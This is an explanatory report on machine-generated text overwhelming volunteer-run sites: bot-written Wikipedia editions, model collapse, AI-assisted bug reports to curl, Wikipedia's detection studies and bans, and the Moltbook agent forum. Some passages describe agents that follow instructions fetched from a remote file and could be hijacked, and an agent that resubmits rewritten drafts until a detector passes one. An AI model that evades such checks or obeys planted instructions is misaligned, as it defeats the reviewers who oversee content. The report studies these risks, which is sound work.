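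Sverker Johansson, a Swedish physicist and linguist, thought he could do better than the bots he came across. His program, Lsjbot, wrote articles for the Swedish Wikipedia and for the editions in Cebuano and Waray, two Philippine languages. For each field, such as animals or rivers, he found databases that covered it and wrote a few hundred sentence templates. The bot filled these in, added a fact box, categories and links, and saved the page. His wife, a native speaker of Cebuano, helped with the templates in that language, which he doesn't speak fluently.

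*Bot-created Wikipedia articles covered in the Wall Street Journal* (The ed17, 2014) repeated the newspaper's figure of 10,000 new articles on a good day, or about one every nine seconds.

| Date | Articles in Swedish | Articles in Cebuano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2013 | 1.0 million | 0.4 million |
| July 2014 | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
| February 2020 | about 3.7 million | 5.4 million |
| 2026 | 2.6 million | 6.1 million |

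By February 2020, Lsjbot had written 99.12% of the articles on the Cebuano Wikipedia. None of the edition's ten most active editors were human, and only five of the top 35 were. Wilson gives the number of active users as 14 in one place and 148 in another. Even if 148 is right, there were about 36,000 articles per active user, compared with about 44 on the English edition. If those 148 users had divided the Lsjbot articles equally and spent one minute reading each article, it would have taken each user about 600 hours.

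The articles were better than these figures suggest. Wilson looked at results from a random sample of 1,000 and found most of them surprisingly well constructed. Unexpectedly, the articles also made a bias in the English edition easier to see, because they were drawn evenly from a database. Researchers in Sydney compared Australian places in the two largest editions and found that the English one paid more attention to cities and less to natural features. But Phiddian reports that volunteers found grammatical and sometimes factual errors in many of the Cebuano pages, and there were far too few people to correct them.

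Johansson had hoped that a large encyclopedia would attract a "critical mass" of readers and editors, but it didn't. This was one of his reasons for retiring the bot, which has been largely inactive since 2021. In 2025 the Cebuano edition got tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, while the English edition got more than 100 million.

Wikipedia's language communities reached different decisions about bot-written articles. Wikipedians rejected a 2018 proposal to delete the whole Cebuano edition, including the articles people had written. Waray editors could not agree whether to allow automatic articles. Swedish editors first accepted Lsjbot and then turned against it. Their edition has shrunk by about 1.1 million articles since early 2020, and Lsjbot probably wrote most of the deleted articles. The Tagalog edition had grown to about 80,000 articles, partly because its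 editors were competing with neighbouring editions. They have also been deleting short articles because they could not maintain them.

### From GeoNames to Wikidata and the map

About four million of Lsjbot's articles are on geography, and their source was GeoNames, a free database of place names and coordinates. *Assessment of the Accuracy of GeoNames Gazetteer Data* (2013) explains that GeoNames combines data from several sources and lets users edit the result. The paper also lists uniqueness, meaning that no place appears twice, among the qualities such a database needs. This is hard to achieve when merging sources, because a park listed under two names can be mistaken for two parks.

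Johansson and his supporters knew the data had faults. Anders, a supporter on the Swedish edition, told a Wikimedia mailing list that the run followed several months of research into the quality of the roughly nine million entries. The bot would skip regions with poor data. It would also leave out wells in the Bahrain desert, mostly because the planners knew too little about them.

These checks could not catch every bad row, and Lsjbot also used each row's coordinates to find a nearby lake, a mountain and the nearest major town to mention in the article. If the database gives a village's latitude only to the whole minute and drops the rest, the village can appear up to 1.85 kilometres from its true position. If a small lake lies in between, the article will put the village on the wrong shore, and it may also name the wrong town as the nearest. Neither false sentence will include the latitude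 that caused the error.

A park in Brooklyn shows how a duplicate travels. The English Wikipedia has it under its common name, Red Hook Park, while the US government's register of place names has the official name, Red Hook Recreational Area. Volunteers for OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, sorted out the confusion in a forum thread, *How should we deal with a feature that was double-mapped*. Their discussion suggests this sequence:

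1. GeoNames had an entry for the park under its official name.
2. Lsjbot wrote a Cebuano article from that entry.
3. Wikidata already had an entry, or "item", for Red Hook Park. The Cebuano article's name didn't match it, so the "recreational area" got a second item.
4. OpenStreetMap also showed the park twice, and each copy acquired a link to a different Wikidata item.

Someone who doubted that the recreational area was a separate park could now have checked four sources and found it in all of them. If each source had a 10% chance of making this mistake independently, the chance of all four making it would be 1 in 10,000, but if three had copied the first, the chance would still be 10%.

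A second Wikidata item was labelled "Red Hook Park" but was really for nearby Coffey Park. Somebody trusted the label and merged the item, as a duplicate, with the one for the real Red Hook Park. A volunteer later had to separate them and correct the name. The two stray items have numbers only 14 apart, and Wikidata numbers its items in order of creation, so both probably came from the same automated batch.

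GeoNames users reinforce the error if they then take Wikidata or Wikipedia as evidence. For example, a user who is unsure about the recreational area might find the Wikidata item and link to it as confirmation. The original entry would then seem to have outside support, although all of that support came from the entry itself. This step is hard to spot because the user seems to have done what a careful editor should do.

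Wikidata editors can record that a statement came from a particular Wikipedia, and a checker can then give it less weight. But this note names only the immediate source. For a statement taken from the Cebuano Wikipedia, the checker would still have to discover that the article came from GeoNames.

Corrections also spread less easily than errors. The volunteers merged the two copies on the map and the two Wikidata items, but neither change altered the GeoNames entry or the Cebuano article. Any program that imports from those can bring the duplicate back. Wikidata's editors have had to deal with such imports in bulk, and one of their discussions in July 2018 was headed "Another cebwiki flood?" ("cebwiki" is the short name of the Cebuano edition).

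### Machine translation in small editions

Lsjbot used only sentences that a native speaker had helped to write. Johansson says that the bot "doesn't invent anything", which is fair apart from errors in its sources and grammar. Machine translation, by contrast, can introduce errors in any sentence. Wilson gives the example of "village pump", the name of Wikipedia's discussion boards, which Google Translate could turn into Portuguese for "bomb the village".

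A small Wikipedia edition may have no reader who would notice an error. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia in two decades. Most of the text came from people who did not speak the language and used translation programs. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. These pages were not strictly the work of bots, because a person saved each one, but someone who can't read the text can hardly check it.

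On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the committee cited the fact that most articles were short or unintelligible, first because of experimental Greenlandic translators and later because of tools such as Google Translate. It also noted that the only active administrator had to find and delete the nonsense. The committee thought the site could harm the language by misrepresenting it, and it sent the remaining content to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

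The decision seems right, because the edition had no writers or readers who could repair it. The Cebuano edition has survived with a similar shortage of people, but its templates produce sentences that make sense, even if they are dull.

The harm can also reach the next translation program. Developers train these programs on text from the web, and for a small language Wikipedia may supply much of that text. Suppose a language has 2,000 articles online, and a translation program produced 1,500 of them. Three quarters of the articles used to train a new program would then come from the older one. If the older program invented a word, that word will appear in many articles, and the new program will learn it as normal usage. People then use the new program to write more articles. Developers seldom publish their training text, so it is hard to establish how far this has damaged any particular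 translation program.

### Model collapse

Researchers call the general form of this problem model collapse. The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in 2024 by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

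The simplest version starts with *n* numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A new normal distribution is then fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average, *x̄*, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from *x̄*.

Measured from the true mean μ, the average squared distance would be σ² in expectation. But *x̄* lies in the middle of the sample, so the distances from it are smaller. The expected difference is the squared distance between *x̄* and μ, which averages σ²/*n*. The expected fitted variance is therefore

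σ² − σ²/*n* = σ²(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Repeatedly drawing *n* numbers from the latest fitted distribution and fitting a new one to them gives an expected variance of σ²((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵏ after *k* rounds. With *n* = 10, the expected variance falls by 10% each round, to about 35% of σ² after ten rounds.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* keeps the expected variance from shrinking, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still collapses to zero. The expected variance stays constant only because a few rare runs end up with enormous variances.

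When language models train on text written by earlier models, rare words and facts disappear first. Suppose a word occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the one before. The chance that the word is missing from a given sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on a sample without the word, the word is permanently lost.

Both examples assume that new data replace the old in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), since in practice new text is added to the human text on the web rather than replacing it. In a simple regression model, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round replaces the data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulate. Their experiments with language models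 and image generators gave similar results.

The bell curve behaves similarly. If each round adds *n* new numbers to the pool and fits the curve to the whole pool, round *t* multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(*nt*²). These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance levels off at sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*) of its original value.

| Rounds, with *n* = 10 | Variance left if new numbers replace the old | Variance left if they are added |
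| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 85% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 84% |

Shumailov and colleagues' own results partly support the reply. When they kept 10% of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

Work published in 2025 narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that accumulating data prevents collapse. They also found that performance declines slowly when the pool of data grows but each model can train on only a fixed amount of it. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found that even one machine-made example in 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Part of the dispute is over definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight meanings of "model collapse" in the literature, and a model that stops improving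 is a much less serious problem than one that produces nonsense.

The reply is convincing for English, which has an enormous stock of older human text, but much weaker for a language like Greenlandic. In the bell-curve example, a first sample of 1,000 keeps 99.8% of the variance, while a first sample of ten keeps only 84%, so a small stock of human text gives less protection. Accumulation also keeps everything in the pool, including invented words. The bell-curve calculation covers only random sampling error, but the Greenlandic translators were producing nonsense from the start.

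The main issue for small languages in 2026 is therefore whether anyone can tell human-written text from machine-made text. Communities can help by keeping machine-made text out, or at least labelling it. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models, but it made an exception for machine translation from other editions. Errors in another edition's bot-written articles can still enter through these translations.

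## Language-model text on volunteer-run sites and the cost of checking it, 2022 to 2026

A language model can produce a plausible encyclopedia article in about a minute, for a few cents at most. Checking the article takes far longer, because somebody has to open every source it cites and look for the claim. At three minutes per citation, checking an article with 20 citations takes an hour. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the effort of writing kept submissions down, since few people would spend an afternoon on an article they didn't care about. Language models have largely removed that limit without making checking by hand any faster.

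Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and academics contribute to Wikipedia, checked 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 using Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is machine-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them, that most of the cited sentences in the flagged articles failed verification, and that cleaning up took longer than writing. A chatbot can cite a real source that does not contain the claim, so a reviewer who confirms only that the source exists will miss the problem.

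People often paste language-model text in by hand, so the account that posts it is not always a bot, but reviewers have to do the same work either way.

### What a backlog does

Suppose people submit λ = 20 posts a day to a site whose volunteers can check μ = 30. If posts arrive at random and the time per check also varies at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1/(μ − λ) days, or 0.1 days in this example.

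| Posts per day, with 30 checks a day | Average wait for a decision |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.4 hours |
| 25 | 4.8 hours |
| 29 | 1 day |
| 29.9 | 10 days |
| 40 | keeps growing |

The wait for a decision gets long well before the number of posts arriving each day (λ) exceeds the number volunteers can check (μ). Once it does, the backlog grows by λ − μ posts a day. If volunteers can check 30 posts a day and language models add 20 a day to the 20 from people, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 900 after 90 days. Someone who submits a carefully written article on that day waits a month for a decision that used to take a couple of hours. If the language-model posts then stop, the volunteers need another 90 days to clear the backlog.

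Reviewers can speed up by checking less carefully, but they then miss more errors and reject more good work. Some may quit. If two of ten equally productive reviewers leave, the site can check only 24 posts a day, and the backlog grows by 16 a day instead of 10. Contributors who give up after a month's wait reduce the queue slightly, but the site loses people who might have become reviewers.

This arithmetic is the same whether the extra posts are good or bad, because twenty excellent posts a day take at least as long to check as twenty bad ones.

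### Security reports to curl

The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay a bounty to people who found security flaws. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that in January 2026 the project received seven submissions within 16 hours, and 20 in the first weeks of the year.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, had already tried several remedies. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he first added a form requiring reporters to declare any use of AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project finally ended the bounty on 1 February.

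Within weeks the junk reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that the project was confirming 15 to 16% of them as real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Nearly all the reporters were using AI. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

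Better models seem a likelier main cause of the change than the end of the bounty, although ending it did remove a motive for sending junk. When Stenberg informally asked other maintainers, those from Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects said they were seeing the same trend. So many projects are unlikely to have changed their payments that winter.

Better reports did not reduce the work. At one report a day and a 15.5% confirmation rate, curl would confirm about 57 vulnerabilities a year, close to Stenberg's forecast of nearly 50 for 2026. The maintainers would also have to read and answer more than 300 reports that did not describe a vulnerability, four to five times as many as in 2024, though many of these point to ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. According to *Daniel's week* (2026), a report Stenberg emails to subscribers, the team received seven reports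 in one week in April and confirmed one. If each took three hours, the team spent 21 hours checking reports to confirm one vulnerability.

Duplicate reports also became more common, and they matched each other in great detail, as would be expected if many people run similar models on the same code.

*curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. The result is the clearest evidence here of how a review queue affects other contributors. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that within days the maintainers were again reviewing features and changes proposed by other people, which they had been neglecting because vulnerability reports "sucked all the air out the room". Only one person emailed Stenberg a report during the break, and he ignored it.

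A pause delays reports without reducing their number, and Stenberg expected a rush of them in August, with more duplicates than usual. Any flaw that somebody found in early July also went unrepaired for at least a month, unless the maintainers found it themselves. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage but said it was too early to know.

The reports have also made curl safer. Before the improvement in spring, Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* cited Stenberg as saying he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

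### How much machine text reaches Wikipedia

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) published the best-known estimate for Wikipedia, now more than two years old, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. To estimate false alarms, they also tested 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with language models, and set each detector to flag about 1% of them.

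GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting the 1% of false alarms gives 4.36%, which the researchers present as a lower bound because detectors also miss some machine text. If *p* is the true share of machine-written articles, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *e* the share of human articles it wrongly flags, then the flagged share is

*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, so *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

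With *f* = 5.36% and *e* = 1%, 4.4% of new articles would be machine-written if the detector caught all such articles, and 7.4% if it caught only 60% of them. The baseline was in fact slightly more than 1%, since the two tools flagged 39 and 31 of the older articles. Using 39 lowers the researchers' own figure to about 4%.

The overlap between the two detectors' results gives some confidence that they were picking up something real. Both flagged the same 45 new articles, when only about five would have overlapped by chance if their errors had been unrelated to each other and to the text. There was no overlap among the older articles.

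Brooks and colleagues then read the 45 articles and their histories. Eight advertised a business or website, including one for an estate in the United Kingdom that was then for sale. Another eight pushed a political viewpoint. Several of the rest were well organised, and their writers seemed to know the subject and to be using a model as a writing tool. On average, English articles flagged by either detector had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general, and far fewer links to other pages.

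*Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) counted every time an editor of the English Wikipedia labelled a page as AI-generated between October 2024 and September 2026. It found 11,882 labels on 11,780 pages. The monthly average rose from about 190 labels before December 2025 to more than 900 afterwards.

That increase reflects the activity of the people checking as much as the text itself. Only 797 editors placed labels, and three of them placed about 70% of the labels that Morgenstern and colleagues could trace to an editor. If one of the three had stopped for a long period, machine text on Wikipedia would have appeared to decline. The researchers also found that editors' reasons were getting shorter, and that more of them only cited a community noticeboard without identifying anything in the text. Tired reviewers might well do this, but so might experienced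 ones who no longer felt a need to explain.

Estimates for existing articles are lower. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* finds an effect of about 1% in certain categories. Beginners use chatbots more. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged just over 10% of the content its students added in the latest term as AI-generated, down from a peak in spring 2025.

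Language-model text is spreading faster on the web, where Wikipedia's editors find many of their sources. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and corrected the results for detector errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. It was 11.6% on the few hundred most widely linked domains, which include Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least linked ones.

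Next, a French technology news outlet, had identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely machine-generated. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). In November, Truong announced in *IA et faux médias* (2026) that Wikimédia France and Next were working together on a moderation tool for such sites. An editor who wrote all their own text may still have cited one of these sites in good faith. A reviewer who finds the claim in the source then also has to check where the source got it.

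### Digg

Digg is a site where users submit links and vote on them, so the voters do most of the checking. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought back the brand in 2025. The new version's open beta began on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot, and closed two months later.

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed bots for the shutdown. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* quotes his statement that spammers had immediately noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned thousands of accounts and used internal and outside tools, but Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that it could no longer trust the votes or the comments. Adding more voters would not have solved this, because the company could not tell which of them were people. Wikipedia's reviewers, by contrast, can still rely on their own judgement when they assess a machine-written article.

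It is hard to say how much bots contributed to the failure. Daily Dot reports that the company also said it had not "found the right product-market fit", and a new site competing with Reddit could easily have failed without bots. Both explanations come from the company, and blaming bots is less embarrassing than admitting poor product-market fit.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's first major response was to speed up deletion. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. This raises μ, the number of queued posts that volunteers can deal with in a day. The rule works only on text with obvious signs, such as leftover chatbot phrases, and better models leave fewer of them.

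On 24 November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline left open whether editors could use them to extend existing articles. On 20 March 2026, a stricter rule prohibited using them to generate or rewrite any article content. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a description of editors "being overwhelmed" by reports about language models in the preceding months. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) says that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

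Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and translate articles from other editions if they know the language well enough to check the result. Under a separate rule for discussion pages, editors can close a topic if the person who opened it relied on a model and won't explain the idea in their own words, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*.

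Such a ban seems useful even without perfect enforcement, because it gives a volunteer who recognises machine text a reason to remove it without first disproving every sentence. Bayer (2026), in *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement*, reviews a paper that argues nobody can enforce such a ban and proposes detailed labels for disclosing how an editor used AI. One reader replied that Wikipedia also forbids undisclosed paid editing, although it cannot stop all of it, and Bayer agreed that an imperfectly enforced rule can be useful. Voluntary labels look less promising after curl's experience with its form, because disclosure works poorly when admitting to AI use makes rejection more likely.

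Wiki Education has moved some of the work of checking back to the contributor. When Pangram flags a student's text, the student gets an automatic email, and staff remove the text if it is already in a live article. The student can restore it only after quoting, for each claim, the paragraph in the source that supports it. This is fairly quick for a student who has read the sources, but one who pasted in a chatbot's answer has to read them first. Wiki Education reports that the share of flagged content has fallen since it introduced these measures in autumn 2025. The method depends on paid staff and on students who want to pass a course, so it would be harder to apply to anonymous editors.

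### Detectors

Most of these detectors are themselves language models or use them. Binoculars works with two. The first part of its calculation is the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is according to a model, given the words before it. Machine text usually has low perplexity because models tend to choose probable words. But a text on a strange subject has high perplexity whoever wrote it, so Binoculars also calculates the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. The score is

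log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity),

and Binoculars flags the text if the score falls below a chosen threshold. A text with logarithms of 2.0 and 2.5 scores 0.8, for example, so a threshold of 0.9 would lead to a flag. Wikipedia is an awkward place to use this method. Brooks and colleagues point out that the models inside their version had trained on Wikipedia, and that Binoculars tends to wrongly flag text from its models' training data.

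Detectors' error rates depend heavily on the test. Graphite, a marketing firm, measured error rates below 2% for three commercial detectors in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four other detectors, first on articles that GPT-4o had written from a title alone, and then on the kinds of edits Wikipedians make, such as continuing a paragraph, summarising an article or making a sentence more neutral. Machine translation also causes problems. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues of 14 detectors, which included human writing machine-translated into English.

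| Text | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- |
| Whole articles, human or GPT-4o (Quaremba and colleagues) | above 93% |
| Realistic edits, human or GPT-4o (Quaremba and colleagues) | 47–73% |
| Human writing (Weber-Wulff and colleagues) | 96% |
| Human writing, machine-translated (Weber-Wulff and colleagues) | 76% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the second row. Detectors that Quaremba and colleagues trained on the same kinds of edit did better, averaging roughly 80 to 92% on anything longer than a single sentence. The machine text came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

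The last row matters because Wikipedia permits machine translations that people have checked. If a detector had a 24% false-positive rate on such text, it would wrongly flag 240 of every 1,000 legitimate translations. Brooks and colleagues found that Binoculars had flagged 57 articles by a leading contributor to the Italian edition, who had translated them from French. GPTZero flagged none of them.

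Even a good detector can wrongly flag many articles when most of them are human-written. If 500 of 10,000 new articles are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 450 machine-written articles and 95 human ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. Using a second detector to confirm the flags would help, but good detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and only ten of the second as AI or mixed.

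The surrounding text can also change how a detector classifies a sentence. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes identical sentences that Pangram classified differently after the text around them changed. Pangram also rated one published article as 93% human even though many of its passages were openly credited to ChatGPT.

Errors of this kind do less harm in statistics, where researchers can estimate and subtract them, than in decisions about one person's article. Letting a detector delete posts automatically would also favour bots over people. Suppose the detector misses one machine-written draft in ten, and an agent can rewrite a rejected post any number of times. If each draft passes or fails independently, the agent has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting a post through within 20 attempts. A person whose own writing is wrongly flagged is unlikely to try 20 times.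 In practice the drafts would not be fully independent, but an agent that could see the detector's score would do better than one that rewrote at random.

Wiki Education therefore treats a flag only as a reason for a person to check the sources. This also makes false alarms less harmful, since a student who wrote the text can show where each claim came from. The larger gap is the machine text that Pangram labels as human, which Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure.

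People make similar mistakes without software. Morgenstern and colleagues compared what Wikipedia's editors treat as signs of AI writing with the signs that students in Vermont gave in 74 surveys. The editors pointed to enthusiasm and a promotional tone, while the students pointed to neutrality and a lack of emotion. A detector trained on one group's judgements would therefore tend to flag writing that the other group considers normal.

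### Useful machine text and other causes of decline

Machine text causes little trouble when a person can check it at a glance. In a trial in Wikipedia's Android app, a model called Descartes suggested short descriptions of articles' subjects, which an editor with the article open can check in a few seconds. Of the suggestions that 256 editors published, 2,125 in total, other editors reverted only 20 (Šakota, Brant et al., 2026, *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App*). Experience still made a difference, as descriptions chosen by editors with more than 50 edits earned an average grade of 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for those chosen by less experienced editors.

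The benefit is less clear for longer text. Bayer summarises a randomised trial in which 36 audiology students in Brazil edited Wikipedia, half of them with ChatGPT. Reviewers who did not know which students had used ChatGPT scored 30 of the resulting texts. ChatGPT improved the language but made no significant difference to the content or the references. One reader called this a win, since the articles were better written and no less accurate. But clumsy prose is a quick sign to reviewers with long queues that a text needs a closer look, and ChatGPT removes that sign. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy in either direction.

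Some declines on these sites have causes other than machine text. Quaremba and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found that language models had little or no effect on how much people used Wikipedia. Search engines may be a separate cause. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI-written summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. Some editors start as readers, so losing visitors could leave fewer people to check articles even if the amount of machine text stayed the same.

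## Agents left to talk to one another: Moltbook and the Agents of Chaos study, early 2026

Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026, was supposed to have no human contributors, unlike Wikipedia and the curl project, where machine-written text took up human volunteers' time. Agents post, comment and vote, and people may only read. Researchers could watch many thousands of agents with different owners share one site, although they often could not tell which posts were the agents' own work.

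### How the forum works

Moltbook copies the format of Reddit, a site where users post to communities on particular topics and vote on each other's contributions. To join, a person signs up an agent and confirms ownership with a public message on X. The agent then reads and posts through an API. Upvotes on its posts and comments raise its "karma" score.

Moltbook's joining instructions suit OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to files, chat accounts and a schedule. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. Moltbook's instructions, which Willison quotes, add an item telling the agent to fetch a file from moltbook.com and follow it if four hours have passed since the last visit. Willison pointed out the risk that the site's owner could abuse this arrangement or an attacker could take over the site. An agent on the default schedule would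 pick up a changed file within four and a half hours, so one bad instruction could reach nearly all such agents in that time and cause a correlated failure.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who valued the site as a registry that ties verified agents to their human owners. Meta said only that existing customers could stay temporarily, but the site was still online late in the year.

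### How many agents took part

Within days, Moltbook claimed on its home page to have more than 1.5 million agents. Neowin's *What is Moltbook?* reports that one researcher said his own agent had registered 500,000 of the accounts. In February, the security firm Wiz got into the site's database and found that the 1.5 million accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Registrations later passed two million.

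Far fewer accounts ever wrote anything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first 3.5 days of activity, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the first month, up to 28 February.

| | First 3.5 days (Holtz's data) | First month (MoltNet) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 6,159 | 148,335 |
| Posts | 13,875 | 1,044,201 |
| Comments | 115,031 | 3,156,286 |
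| Posts without a comment | 5.4% | 65.6% |
| Comments that answer another comment | about 7% | 0.5% |
| Pairs of agents with replies in both directions | 10.9% | 2.9% |

### Many comments, few conversations

The last two rows of the table measure whether agents were talking to each other or only reacting to posts. Reply depth is a comment's distance from the original post, so a comment on the post has depth 1 and a reply to that comment has depth 2. A long discussion between two agents produces a deep chain of replies, but if 100 agents each comment once on the post, all 100 comments have depth 1. Holtz found a mean depth of 1.07 and a maximum of 5. Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of ten or more when a conversation develops.

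Reciprocity measures how often an agent that receives a reply from another ever replies to it. Holtz puts it at 19.7%, compared with 30 to 70% in some human networks, and Feng and colleagues put it at 2.9%. The two figures seem to use different units. Holtz's is a share of one-way links, while Feng and colleagues' description suggests that theirs is a share of pairs of agents. Holtz's network has 70,145 links between 63,246 pairs, so 6,899 pairs must have links in both directions. Those pairs account for 19.7% of the links (2 × 6,899 / 70,145) but only 10.9% of the pairs (6,899 / 63,246). If Feng and colleagues did count pairs, reciprocity over the month was about a quarter of the early level, not a seventh. The two studies may also have counted reply depth slightly differently.

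The four-hour timetable could explain some of this. If 6,159 agents each visit once every four hours, one arrives every 2.3 seconds on average, so a new post gets a comment almost at once. In Holtz's data, the median wait for a first comment was 24 seconds. But the agent that wrote the post may not return for hours, and two agents on this timetable would need about 20 hours to exchange ten replies. More than half of the posts Holtz collected date from 30 January, and his data end the next morning, so most threads had little time to grow. But even over the whole month, which gave agents plenty of time to reply, Feng and colleagues found no more conversation than Holtz did, so most agents apparently did not go back to answer.

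The rise in posts without comments has a more specific cause, a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 that let accounts create and trade tokens by publishing posts in a fixed, machine-readable format. These posts made up 57.2% of all posts in the month. On 9 February there were 356,389 of them, about four a second and 96% of everything posted that day. This is a pure case of crowding, since the token posts left little room for other posts but did not contradict or delete them. Even if no token post received a comment, at least a fifth of the other posts must also have gone unanswered.

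Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. The most common, which appeared 2,623 times, began with a complaint that "we are drowning in text", and the second most common advertised a cryptocurrency. A language model that writes a long message twice will usually vary the wording, so exact copies suggest that a script was posting stored text. Loose paraphrases were rare. Two non-duplicate messages picked at random shared on average only about 4% of their combined vocabulary.

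### Who got the attention

A few agents did most of the writing. Holtz calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.839, where 0 means everyone contributes equally and 1 means one account contributes everything. The average agent replied to 11.7 others, but the median agent replied to one. Feng and colleagues' figures also imply that a small share of agents wrote the comments. They report an average of 137.8 comments per agent, but their totals give only 21. The higher number makes sense if they averaged only over agents that commented, which would be about 22,900 agents, or 15% of the total.

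De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed a larger collection of more than four million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. They found that popularity was very unequal and that interest in a post faded over time, much as on human sites. One difference was that a post with twice as many comments typically had less than twice as many upvotes. They concluded that the agents' collective behaviour has structural similarities to human social systems.

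Holtz is more cautious about such similarities, because networks without social interaction can have them too. Suppose every agent comments on whichever post the site lists first. A few posts will then collect most of the comments, and each will get fewer once it drops down the list, even if no agent reads another's comment. Reply depth and reciprocity are better evidence of social interaction, and both were low on Moltbook.

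### Rewards, norms and influence

Researchers disagree about whether the agents changed one another's behaviour. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to rewards. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its highest-scoring post, and found that this share was larger for agents with more karma.

Part of that result could appear even if votes had no effect. If an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its *n* posts, the expected share that comes afterwards is

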